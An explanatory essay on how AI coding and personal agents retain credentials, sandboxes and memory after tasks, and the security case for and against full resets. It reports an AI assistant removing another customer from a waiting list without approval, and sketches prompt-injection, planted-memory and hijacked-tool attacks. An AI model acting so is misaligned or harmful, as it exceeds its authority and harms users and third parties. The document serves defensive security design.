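# Why AI Agents Keep Their Access After a Task Ends, and Which Safeguards Still Work

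## What an agent holds when its task ends

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and calls other software to do it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts: a model that plans, a memory that stores knowledge and past actions, tools for jobs such as reading files or running commands, and an environment in which the tools act. To do useful work, an agent needs permissions, somewhere to run and some knowledge of the job, which a team supplies before the work starts. What happens to these afterwards is a separate decision, which the team can easily fail to make.

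Suppose a small company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes its web shop add tax twice on some invoices. A task like this, with a defined start and end, is an episode. The company gives the agent a token for its GitHub repository, so that the agent can read the code and submit a change, and a service account with its cloud provider, so that the agent can read the invoice logs. The agent also gets a sandbox, which is an isolated machine with the shop's software packages installed, and a notes file about the project. GitHub sells a similar arrangement. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, that agent works in a temporary environment, can change only one repository per run, opens a single pull request (a proposed change for people to review) and stops after 59 minutes at most.

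The agent then makes the ordinary mess of software work. It installs a missing package, reproduces the wrong invoice, fills a small local database with test orders, starts the shop's server and edits three files. It adds two lines to the notes. A developer reads the pull request and merges it, and the task is over. Everything the company handed out still exists, along with a good deal that the agent made on the way:

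- Access: the repository token, the service account and its permissions, and any further keys or tokens that the agent obtained through them.
- Environment: the files, packages and caches in the sandbox, any saved copies of it, and the server and database, which are still running.
- Memory: the notes file, the log of the session, and any procedure the agent saved for reuse, such as a script that rebuilds an invoice from the logs.

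A reset returns all of this to a fixed starting state when the episode ends. The clawback is the part of a reset that takes back what the agent received or acquired. Neither undoes the fix, which is now in the repository.

### Access

A token is a string that lets its holder use a service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many of these tokens, defines two types. An access token goes to the service and allows specific kinds of access for a set time. A refresh token goes only to the server that issues tokens and serves only to obtain new access tokens. If an agent's software holds both, it sends the access token with every request until the service rejects it as expired, then sends the refresh token to the issuing server to get a new access token. This can happen without anyone noticing, so how long the agent keeps its access usually depends on the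 refresh token's lifetime.

A service account is an account for software. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes one as having its own email address and permissions, and any program that logs in as the account can reach everything it can. Programs commonly log in in one of two ways. The company can attach the account to a machine, where programs then collect access tokens automatically, or it can create a key, a secret file that a program uses to sign a request and exchange it for an access token. By default, Google Cloud's access tokens expire after an hour, but its keys never expire. An account with such a key provides standing access, which is permission that stays valid whether or not a task is under way.

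How much access the company has to revoke therefore depends on which credential someone chose at the start. GitHub alone documents nine types. Here are the ones a bug-fixing agent might get, with Google Cloud's two for comparison.

| Credential | Lifetime | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions job token | One job | The end of the job |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | Expiry, or the app's owner |
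| GitHub App user token | 8 hours by default | Expiry, or the user |
| GitHub App refresh token | 6 months | Expiry, or the user |
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | Up to a year, or unlimited | The chosen date, its owner or an organization owner |
| GitHub classic personal token | Long-lived | Its owner, or a year without use |
| GitHub deploy key | Long-lived | A repository administrator |
| Google Cloud access token | 1 hour by default | Expiry |
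| Google Cloud service account key | Unlimited by default | Whoever deletes it |

Expiry is a limit the issuer sets in advance, and it takes effect even if nobody remembers the credential. Revocation requires a person or program to know that the credential exists and ask the issuer to cancel it early. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how software makes that request. The software sends the token back to the issuing server, which invalidates it at once, though the change may take a while to reach other servers. Some access tokens contain their own proof of validity, so a service can accept them without consulting the issuer. Cancelling the refresh token may therefore stop the supply of new access tokens while the latest one works until it expires. Similarly, Google Cloud warns that deleting a service account key does not revoke the short-lived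 credentials already issued from it.

If the company used the job token, nobody has to act. If a developer pasted in a classic personal token, that developer should delete it, because the organization's owners can't directly see individual tokens of this type and generally need a token's actual value to revoke it. The service account is harder to deal with, because an administrator has to find out whether anything else depends on it, and Google Cloud acknowledges that customers may lose track of which account serves which purpose. Google Cloud advises disabling an unused account first and deleting it later, since an administrator can switch a disabled account back on. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agent research, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that the harness, the software that surrounds the model and handles its credentials, must revoke access when a task ends.

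Removing an agent's access after a task mostly takes up people's time, because they have to set it up again for the next one. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* explains that nobody can restore a revoked token, so someone has to create a new one. A deleted service account can take more work to replace. A new account with the same name does not inherit the old permissions, because Google Cloud ties those to a hidden identifier instead of the name, so someone has to grant them all again.

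The company could also avoid giving the agent the real token. Anthropic does this for cloud sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the sandbox holds a limited stand-in, and a service outside the sandbox checks the stand-in and swaps it for the user's GitHub token on the way to GitHub. With this kind of credential proxy, the agent never holds the real token, but the token still exists outside the sandbox, and someone still has to decide how long it should last.

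### Environment

Each of those cloud sessions gets a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a larger one, with a new copy of the repository. This is a typical sandbox. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, it does so on a machine that nobody else uses.

A reset has to deal with both the files on a sandbox's disk and the working memory of its running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, makes this distinction. If a reset restores only the files and nobody stops the shop's server, the server keeps working from file contents that no longer exist on the disk.

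A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox from which a team can start another. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, compare it to a saved game. Suppliers differ in what they save and for how long. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, briefly pauses the machine and copies its files and running programs, and the copy stays until someone deletes it, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026). Anthropic's cached environments keep only files. In the first session, a setup script installs what the project needs. Anthropic then copies the resulting disk, and later sessions start from that copy for roughly seven days. Those sessions have the packages the script installed, but a database it started is no longer running, and anything the agent installed during an earlier session is missing.

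A copy of the machine that holds only what the setup script installed is the fixed starting state, so a team can reuse it every day and still reset fully. A copy made after the agent has worked is a leftover that contains the agent's mistakes and may also contain its access. If a key file was on the disk, or a token was in the memory of a running program, a full snapshot will include it, and unless someone has cancelled the credential, it will work again when the machine is restored. Because a snapshot can preserve credentials this way, the three groups of leftovers overlap.

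In the invoice bug example, fully resetting the environment means stopping the server and the database, destroying the sandbox, and deleting every cache and snapshot that contains the agent's work. The platform does most of this automatically on a temporary machine, but someone on the team has to do it on a long-lived development machine or when snapshots don't expire.

The loss depends on what the next attempt starts from, and Graviet and Shah describe four possibilities. If the next agent starts from the original repository, it has nothing from the earlier attempt. If it starts from written notes and a patch (a record of the changed lines), it has the code and some explanation, but no packages or databases. A copy of the disk adds those. Only a full snapshot adds the running programs, and even then the new agent does not have the earlier agent's understanding of the machine. Graviet and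 Shah were studying agents that had failed and needed another try. After a success like the invoice fix, the changed code is already in the repository, so the company loses only the test orders, the extra package and a running server.

### Memory

A language model does not carry a conversation from one session into the next unless software supplies it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Information carries over through files, which contain instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes from their corrections. An agent's persistent memory consists of the notes, logs and learned procedures that it can read in later sessions.

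In the example, the two new lines in the notes file might be "The tests fail unless someone loads the sample orders first" and "The tax code is in the shipping module for historical reasons." How to clear them depends on where the file is stored. If the agent saved its notes in the repository, destroying the sandbox doesn't remove them, and the next session will download them with the rest of the code. Someone has to remove them as a change to the project.

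Some suppliers host an agent's memory themselves. GitHub's Copilot Memory, for example, stores facts about a repository, such as its coding conventions. GitHub deletes a fact that goes unused for 28 days, but successful use may restart the 28 days, so a fact that keeps proving useful could last indefinitely. Repository owners can review and delete stored facts. They can also switch the feature off for a repository, as announced in GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Switching it off stops Copilot from storing and reading repository facts but doesn't delete the existing ones.

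Logs are a slightly different case, since the company may want to know next month what the agent did to its invoices. A full reset can keep the logs, as long as the company moves them somewhere the agent cannot read them.

After a memory reset, the next agent has to rediscover the details about the sample orders, or a developer has to explain them again. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) presents less re-explaining as a benefit of the feature.

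### Agents that keep running, and authority that stays behind

Suppose the company likes the fix and leaves the agent running to watch for more invoice bugs. An administrator can see the agent and stop it, but its work has no obvious end. *Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes a long task, which finishes when its objective is resolved, from a long-lived setting, in which an agent looks after conditions that span many tasks. A rule to reset an agent when its task ends does not settle when to reset a long-lived one, so the company would have to choose a time, such as every night or after every bug.

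Suppose the agent stopped when the developer merged the fix, and the platform destroyed the sandbox, but nobody deleted the service account key. Although no agent is running, a copy of the key still gives access to the invoice logs, and a job that the agent scheduled to run every night may keep using the account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an AI-driven process can persist even when no individual model runs continuously. Memory, scheduled execution and continuing services can all extend the process. Ordinary design choices are enough to cause this, without any desire for self-preservation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a related case in which a stored condition can trigger a calendar or trigger agent to act long after the conversation that created the condition.

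The phrase "persistent agent" is ambiguous because it can describe either of these situations. Zhu and Cai distinguish several kinds of persistence, four of which matter most when a task ends. Interaction persistence keeps a conversation going over several turns. Task persistence lets work pause and resume, so the agent could leave the invoice fix half done on Friday and finish it on Monday. Environmental persistence means that the world stays changed, or goes on changing, while the agent is not observing it. Authority persistence means that credentials or permission remain valid after the original interaction. Zhu and Cai also list episodic memory and skill persistence, which correspond to the notes and the saved script.

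A system can have any of these without the others, and Zhu and Cai treat lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, which seems right. If somebody moves the tax code, the line in the notes file becomes wrong, and the next agent may waste ten minutes on it. The service account key still works as well as it did on the first day, including for a purpose that nobody at the company approved.

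### Four pressures against a full reset

The safety argument for resets is that an agent that keeps nothing from a finished task has less to misuse. But the company faces four pressures not to reset it.

- Efficiency: an agent that starts from nothing spends time and computing power repeating work that a saved state would have spared it.
- Developer convenience: people dislike approving the same permissions and explaining the same code twice.
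- Task continuity: one job often runs over several episodes, and a reset between them can lose the thread.
- Re-provisioning cost: somebody has to build the workspace and the access again from nothing, and pay for it.

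## The case for taking everything back after each task

Some people think teams should do a full reset after every episode despite these drawbacks, even if the agent did nothing wrong and will be back at work in an hour. They argue partly from what a designer can show about an agent that always starts in the same state, and partly from ordinary computer security, which is much older than AI agents.

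### Why one safe episode could be enough

Suppose the company with the invoice bug wants to know whether its coding agent could ever delete customer records. If the agent starts every episode with the same access, the same clean machine and an empty memory, its behavior depends only on that starting state and the task. The company can therefore study a single episode by checking what text could reach the agent, which tools it could call and what those tools could do. If no task leads to a deletion from that starting state, no series of tasks does either, because every episode starts from the same state.

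A model's output is partly random, so in practice the company would estimate the risk of deletion instead of ruling it out. The argument still works, because if the risk is at most *p* in any one episode, the risk over *n* episodes is at most *n* × *p*.

An agent that keeps notes or keys after a task is much harder to check. With ten kinds of task and a full reset, the company has ten cases to examine. Without the reset, the starting point for the sixth task depends on the previous five, which have 100,000 (10⁵) possible sequences. The company also can't assume that *p* stays the same, since one bad note or leftover key may raise it for every later episode.

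*Always-On Agents* states this argument most clearly. When an agent resets between tasks, most of the safety reasoning covers a single episode, and the agent is considered well behaved if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. According to the survey, this reasoning fails "once retained state can license future behavior". For instance, an agent can save a procedure that worked once and run it again in a situation it doesn't fit. An attacker can also plant a false memory during an ordinary session, and it may take effect months later. Filtering the later prompt won't help, because the harmful text is already in the agent's memory.

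A reset also saves the designer a lot of work. The survey lists five rules that a persistent agent should obey, including that an expired permission must never authorize an action and that deleting a fact must also delete the summaries made from it. An agent that forgets everything obeys all five automatically. If the agent keeps its state, the designer has to enforce the rules, and the survey found little research to draw on. Of the 435 works it coded, 72 dealt with what authorizes a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offered any way to roll stored state back. Still, the survey does not recommend resetting everything. It describes the resetting agent as safe "in a narrow sense" but useless for work that spans many sessions, and it calls for better control of what agents keep.

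Some tests of agents already assume a full reset. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), every episode has a fresh session, environment and workspace. The server may keep the model loaded, but no information passes from one episode to the next. A score from such a test describes an agent that starts from nothing, so it may no longer apply once a company lets its agent collect six months of notes.

The premise that nothing survives is flawed, though, because the agent's work is supposed to survive. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list its 143 tools and sort them by effect. Six of the ten kinds of effect outlasted a reset of the agent's context: committing to a repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a future run and starting another agent. The exact numbers don't matter much, because this was one session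 and the agent sorted the tools from their own descriptions. But Takashita's explanation, that the agent helps people through the same channels by which it affects its next run, applies widely.

A thorough reset can cancel the scheduled run and stop the second agent, but it leaves the commit in place, and the next agent will read any misleading comment in it. So the company must show that an episode is safe even when the repository contains whatever earlier episodes left there. That is slightly more than the simple argument suggests, and harder to show, but it is still a question about one episode.

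### Drexler's bounded services

The preference for short, limited jobs over lasting agents owes a lot to K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Much discussion of AI risk at the time assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent with open-ended goals. Such an agent would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead proposed a collection of AI services, each optimized to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

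Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in text, puts out text and stops. It may need to know a lot about history or chemistry to do this well, but it has no use for self-preservation, and trying to acquire resources would make it a worse translator. Drexler argues that this holds however intelligent the system is. In slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) listed "resources, autonomy" as the default goals in the agent model and completing the task as the default goal in the service model.

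In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that an AI system's objective should cover a limited space, time and scope, and should penalize both resource use and unintended effects. Under those conditions, optimizing the system harder should reduce its side effects, because they are penalized and bring no reward. Drexler also points out that computers store memory separately, which lets developers separate doing a task from learning across tasks. One of the outside controls he lists is "checkpoint/restart to control information retention", which is in effect a memory reset, since developers reload a system from a saved state so that it keeps only what they want it to keep. He also argues that several AI systems will find it harder to collude in deceiving people if each memory-free copy faces one decision and knows nothing of earlier ones.

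Drexler still expects developers to gather experience from many deployed systems and use it to build better ones, but this learning happens outside the system that is doing the work. The resources in these passages are mostly computation and information, so applying the same limits to passwords and cloud accounts goes beyond them, though it is a natural extension.

Drexler expected efficient training to leave out unneeded abilities, so that a translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, but today's coding agents run on general models. The model that fixes the invoice bug could also write a convincing phishing email. Since training doesn't confine the model to its task, the team has to do so through what it hands over and takes back. That arguably makes resets more important to Drexler's position now than they were in 2019. *Reframing Superintelligence* also concedes that there is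 no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working closely together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

### Less for a thief or a misdirected agent to use

The security argument does not depend on what the agent wants. It rests on the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". People usually apply the principle to the choice of permissions, such as letting the agent read the invoice logs but not change them. Supporters of full resets can fairly apply it to time as well, because the agent needs no privileges for a job once it is complete.

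Security engineers call the resulting design zero standing privilege. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes it as issuing temporary administrative credentials only when an active task requires them. Companies first used it for human administrators, who would prove their identity, show an approval and get a time-limited session. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends the same for agents, with access that covers one task and ends automatically when the task does. Agents may need this even more than people do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often doesn't know in advance which tools a task will require. A team that grants permissions beforehand therefore has to guess, and granting too many is the safer way to ensure the agent can finish the work.

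The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, calls strict adherence to least privilege critical and gives a hypothetical example. To reduce friction, an organization gives its AI purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never checks the permissions again. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. If the organization had taken the access back after each purchase, the attacker would have had only the permissions for the purchase under way.

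An agent can misuse leftover access even if nobody steals its credentials. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Suppose the invoice agent is now updating the shop's help pages and reads a comment telling it to copy customers' invoices to an outside address. The agent can comply if it still has the service account key, but not if somebody deleted the key after the tax bug.

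In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tried to measure how much access an agent holds without needing it. The data were 600 invented office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it required, out of fifteen, and riskier permissions counted for more. The baseline was an agent that always holds all fifteen. On 100 test tasks, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and also choosing permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since it includes permissions that a task needed and lost. Still, in this data, most of an agent's department permissions were irrelevant to its current task.

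Resetting an agent's access after a task does not prevent harm during the task. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal. Taking back its access afterwards would not have restored the customer's place. Tighter permissions might have prevented the removal, so least privilege covers this case, but only through the limits it sets while the agent is working.

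### How many credentials are live at once

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, shows how quickly leftover access builds up. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. For credentials, this becomes:

*live credentials = credentials issued per day × average lifetime in days*

Suppose a company runs 200 agent tasks a day and issues one credential for each. If each credential lasts 90 days, the company will have 200 × 90 = 18,000 live credentials once the first ones expire. If each lasts 20 minutes, or 1/72 of a day, the company will have an average of 200 ÷ 72, or about 3, live at a time.

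A shorter lifetime also makes a stolen credential less useful. If credentials are issued at a steady rate, a thief who copies a live one at random will have, on average, half its lifetime left to use it.

| Lifetime | Average number live | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18,000 | 45 days |
| 8 hours | 67 | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes |

These figures assume that tasks arrive evenly around the clock. If all 200 arrive during an eight-hour working day, the 20-minute design has about eight live credentials at a time during those hours and none at night, which hardly changes the comparison.

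A few exceptions can greatly increase the number of live credentials. Suppose 198 of a day's 200 tasks use 20-minute credentials, but the other two run into trouble and somebody issues a 90-day credential to finish each one. At two a day, the 90-day credentials build up to 180 live at once, while the other 198 tasks account for about 3. An exception rate of 1% has multiplied the total by about 60, which is a good reason for a rule that covers every task, including the ones that run into trouble.

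The sum gives every credential the same weight, although some allow far more access than others. A company that used one permanent key for all 200 tasks would have a count of 1 and appear to beat the 20-minute design, but that key would have to open everything that any of the tasks might need. In a real example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user logs an agent in with a classic GitHub token that has full repository permission. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository that the user can reach. That one token might well be more useful to a thief than a thousand tokens that can each read only a single log file.

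The sum also leaves out how well the company guards each credential. The Australian guidance warns that attackers can steal keys that organizations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. A long-lived token in a well-run credential proxy may be safer than a short-lived one in a sandbox where the agent runs code from the internet. Short lifetimes also require a service that can issue new credentials all day, so some lasting authority remains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends separating an agent's proof of identity from its permission to act, so that proof of identity alone does not grant access to everything. But the issuing service still needs protection, because an attacker who controlled it could create as many credentials as they wanted.

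### If the rule slows people down

The strongest objection to all this is that people get around rules that slow them down. A developer who has to request access, wait, rebuild the workspace and explain the project again will do it for a while, but under a deadline will paste in a personal token that works everywhere and never expires. The strict policy then leaves the company less secure than a moderate one would have. The organization in the purchasing example granted broad access for this reason.

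Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it "routinely and automatically", a principle they called psychological acceptability. Manual resets fail this test. At 200 tasks a day, someone would have to delete a key, destroy a sandbox and clear a notes file 200 times.

Defenders of full resets reply that software should choose the permissions for each task, so that nobody has to. Noyan argues that this is possible for agents in a way it never was for employees. Companies gave people permissions by role because they could not work out what each person needed for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as written text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before work begins. Noyan's program was a small language model that took about fourteen minutes to train.

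However, it made too many mistakes to run unattended. In the full system, 23% of test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10% while rarely granting unneeded permissions, and no version managed both. With a larger commercial model, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, but the model granted more unneeded ones. If the 23% held at a company with 200 tasks a day, 46 would fail or stop to ask a person for access, and after a week somebody would probably widen the permissions.

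Revoking access is easier to automate than granting it. A program that chooses permissions has to predict what the agent will need, while one that revokes them needs only a complete list of what the agent received or obtained and a reliable signal that the task is over. A team could let a person decide what the agent gets and still have software remove all of it at the end. But the next task needs a new grant, so a team that resets after every task has to choose permissions again each time, which is the harder problem, in addition to any work needed to rebuild the workspace.

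## The case for letting agents keep their machines, accounts and memory

If an agent keeps its permissions, nobody has to choose them again. Many people want an agent to keep its machine, or to have an account that lasts through a long job, and either tends to bring lasting access with it, though few defend leftover credentials for their own sake. They object that full resets make the agent repeat work and make some useful jobs impossible.

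### A computer instead of a sandbox

In a January 2026 essay, *Code And Let Live*, Kurt Mackey of the cloud company Fly.io argues that an agent should have a computer, meaning a machine with lasting storage that doesn't necessarily vanish after one job. Fly.io had sold temporary sandboxes for years, but he now calls them obsolete. The company sells the longer-lived machines as Sprites. Mackey creates one, installs a video program and finds it still there days later. An idle Sprite sleeps and stops incurring computing charges, so there is little financial reason to delete it. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, cites Fly.io's estimate that a small web app awake for 30 hours a month would cost about $4.

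Mackey first argues that rebuilding an agent's machine is wasteful. Most software depends on other people's packages, and an agent on a fresh machine has to install them before it can run tests. According to Mackey, the industry is spending tens of millions of dollars on ways to save and restore temporary sandboxes, and it could avoid the problem by not deleting them. He asks whether developers set up a new development environment whenever they start a new change, which they generally don't.

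The comparison is fair on time, but a fresh build also catches mistakes. In the invoice example, the agent installed a missing package. If it forgot to add the package to the project's list, the fix would keep working on the agent's own machine for months and fail everywhere else. The company could catch that mistake by running the final tests on a clean machine while keeping the agent's, so catching mistakes is a weak reason to wipe the workspace. The strength of Mackey's point depends mostly on how long a rebuild takes.

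Mackey also argues that teams who wipe the sandbox end up keeping the data anyway, in a clumsier form. An agent needs realistic data, so these teams set up file storage or a database for it outside the sandbox. Agents also write "plan files", which record what is done and what remains for the next session. He says these prose files are often just badly encoded databases.

He doesn't mention that wiping the sandbox can also affect security. The agent then has to keep its data in an outside database, which usually needs a login, so wiping can increase the number of credentials it requires. If the invoice agent could leave its test orders on its own disk, the company would have to give it one less password.

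Mackey also complains about time limits. Suppliers set them to suit typical work, and he guesses that 99% of sandboxed runs need less than about 15 minutes. But he had an agent build the documentation for Fly.io's own service by writing examples and testing them against the service one at a time, and in jobs like that the waiting alone can exceed a sandbox's limit. Such jobs are rare by his estimate, but they may well be among the most valuable. However, this complaint is about stopping an agent in the middle of a job, so a team could allow longer jobs and still reset everything afterwards.

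Mackey's last practical example is harder to reconcile with a reset. Phoenix.new, a coding agent that Chris McCord built, runs on the same machine as the web app it has written and can read the app's logs. When a user triggers an error, the agent notices and investigates. Mackey concedes that this took a lot of work to set up and that a developer could now send the logs to an agent somewhere else, but he thinks it is easier to leave the machine alone. Either way, the agent has a continuing job, which would end if the team wiped everything once the code was written.

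Mackey then goes further, and says most of his own team doesn't believe him about this part. He built a program with Claude to manage his children's devices. It had been running for a month on the Sprite where the agent built it, and he saw no reason ever to move it. Claude also handled the certificate that Apple requires for sending notifications to managed devices. The program presumably keeps that certificate on the Sprite or somewhere the Sprite can reach. If so, an agent that keeps this machine also keeps some control over the children's devices, even if nobody thinks of this as leaving it with credentials.

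Mackey writes, "Obviously, I'm trying to sell you something here," and adds that this doesn't make him wrong. That's true, but nearly all his examples come from his own company, and the essay has no measurements of time lost or jobs cut short. Willison, who discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work, liked Sprites for a partly opposite reason. He wants a sandbox he can throw away if an agent damages it, and he describes taking a snapshot of a clean machine, running untrusted code, then restoring the snapshot. Customers can therefore use the same product to reset an agent's workspace after every task.

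Mackey also proposes using snapshots to recover from accidents. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its owner can restore the machine from a snapshot. This works for damage that somebody notices, but it doesn't work for a stolen key or an unnoticed instruction in the agent's notes. Mackey doesn't discuss attackers who leave something behind.

### How far other suppliers followed

Later in 2026, Fly.io compared Sprites with seven competing products in *Everyone says computers now*. It checked whether each machine keeps files, keeps programs running, has a permanent web address and can log in to services without holding the keys. Fly.io chose these criteria, and Sprites meets all of them. Fly.io acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully objective, but the details are still useful. "Not documented" below means that Fly.io found no answer in the supplier's public documentation.

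| Product | How long files last | Longest single session | Keeps credentials out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly.io Sprites | No expiry | No limit | Yes |
| E2B | No expiry while paused | 24 hours on the Pro plan | No |
| Vercel | 30 days after last use, by default | 24 hours on the Pro plan | Yes |
| Modal | 30 days by default | Not documented | Not documented |
| Runloop | Kept when suspended | Not documented | Yes |
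| Northflank | Kept on a storage volume | No limit | Not documented |
| Daytona | Kept | Not documented | Not documented |
| Blaxel | Kept through standby | Not documented | Not documented |

All eight now keep files in some form, and Vercel made this its default during 2026. The industry seems to agree with Mackey that customers dislike rebuilding, but it may not have got the idea from Fly.io, since his essay already complained about how much other companies were spending on saving and restoring sandboxes. The session limits also matter less than they appear to, because at E2B and Vercel the timer restarts when a machine pauses and resumes, so there is no real limit on its total life.

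Suppliers differ more over running programs. Most pause them and resume them later, which doesn't preserve everything. When Blaxel restores a machine, its programs resume, but their connections to outside databases have closed. Modal creates a new machine from a snapshot, so a job queued for the old one has no machine to run on.

Fly.io wants agents to keep their machines, but it is strict about credentials. *Everyone says computers now* says the worst option is the industry's usual practice, which is to put a key inside the sandbox and hope the model doesn't reveal it. Fly.io, Vercel and Runloop use credential proxies instead. Fly.io's proxy can also limit what the credential allows. If a user connects a Sprite to a Discourse forum, for example, the agent gets that user's permissions but not an administrator's.

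But a proxy that stays connected still gives the agent standing access. The agent can send requests through it at any hour, even months after the task has ended.

The page ends with the claim that a sandbox needs somebody to manage it, while a computer is still there with the server running after people stop paying attention to it. This persistence is convenient for developers, but it is a problem for administrators who have to find and remove old access. Every Sprite has a public web address, and a request to that address wakes the machine, so a forgotten one can start up again. It can also contact any site on the internet unless its owner restricts it.

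### An account of its own for a job that takes weeks

The main argument for letting agents keep a machine is that it saves work, while the argument for lasting accounts is that some jobs take longer than a login session lasts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, gives the example of an agent that onboards a new employee. Over days or weeks, the agent has to order equipment from IT, create a human resources record and enroll the employee in benefits programs. The paper describes this as fundamentally incompatible with short-lived tokens that depend on a person's login session.

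Suppose a manager starts the agent on Monday and the laptop arrives nine days later. By then the manager may have logged out, gone on holiday or left the company. If the agent was working through the manager's session, it stops when that session ends, and the new employee has a laptop but no benefits. If somebody keeps the session open, the agent can do whatever the manager can, and everything it does appears in the logs as the manager's actions.

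South proposes giving the agent a durable delegated identity. The company lists the agent in its directory as a separate entity that can log in by itself for as long as the job lasts. When the agent acts for someone, its token names both the person who delegated the work and the agent doing it. This makes the logs more useful and lets administrators transfer responsibility for the agent when the person who started it changes jobs.

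The agent doesn't need permission for everything in advance, either. If the new employee's signing bonus exceeds the company's limit, the agent can send an approval request to the right person's own device and continue with the other steps while it waits.

Companies have some interest in agents like this. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* announced agents that a team can share and that continue long workflows while people are away. Tying such an agent to one employee's login would make little sense. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, although the agent's builder can alter this.

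South acknowledges that a durable identity is also valuable to attackers. An attacker who took over the onboarding agent could act in several company systems for a long time. Revoking its token would not be enough, because the agent would still be registered and the other systems would still trust it. The company would have to delete the identity from its central directory, notify every connected system, remove the agent from each list of permitted users, and transfer or shut down anything the agent owned. South warns that failing to do this leaves a persistent backdoor. A standard message exists for deleting a user from many systems at once, but in October 2025 the work to extend it to agents was still experimental.

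The onboarding example is hypothetical, but agents do sometimes need access for longer than a login session. The example doesn't justify keeping access after the task, though, because onboarding ends. Once the employee has a laptop, an account and benefits, the company could remove the agent's identity or, more conveniently, leave its name in the directory with no permissions.

In a growing company, though, an agent that handles onboarding might rarely be idle. If the company hires one person a week and each onboarding takes three weeks, then by Little's law the agent has an average of three under way. A rule that removes its access when it is idle would hardly ever apply. The company would instead have to give the agent separate permissions for each new employee's records and end them one by one, which is more work than giving it access to the whole human resources system.

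### Personal agents that act through their users' accounts

Consumers have recently started giving agents lasting access too. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, which the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Muse can order groceries or phone customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), which also reports that some experts have privacy concerns. Three weeks later, OpenAI presented a competing product, dots, in *Introducing dots*. Each dot has its own computer, uses the apps its owner connects and keeps working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

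Many of the jobs OpenAI suggests for dots have no obvious end. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal, or watching several websites for a suitable apartment. If the dot lost access to its owner's email every evening, it could not notice a new bill until the owner reconnected the account.

On 2 December, dots became able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, the owner approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the owner clears the dot's cookies. If the password comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never sees it. That protects the password, but a dot that is already signed in doesn't need it to read messages or place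 an order.

OpenAI requires owners to carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money or changing a password, and it designed dots to ask before making a payment. For other actions in connected apps, the choices on OpenAI's permissions page range from approving a single action to "Always allow", which is available on some personal accounts and lets the agent repeat supported actions without asking. OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against prompt injection reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

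South points out that people who face constant permission requests start to approve them by reflex, at which point the requests no longer protect anyone. Thinking carefully about one lasting permission may therefore be safer than approving every action separately.

Memory is harder for a dot's owner to take back than access, since signing the dot out of a shop takes only a minute or two. The dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner and learns the owner's preferences as it works. Xcelcor reports that owners cannot view or delete individual dot memories, and that switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but leaves what the dot already has.

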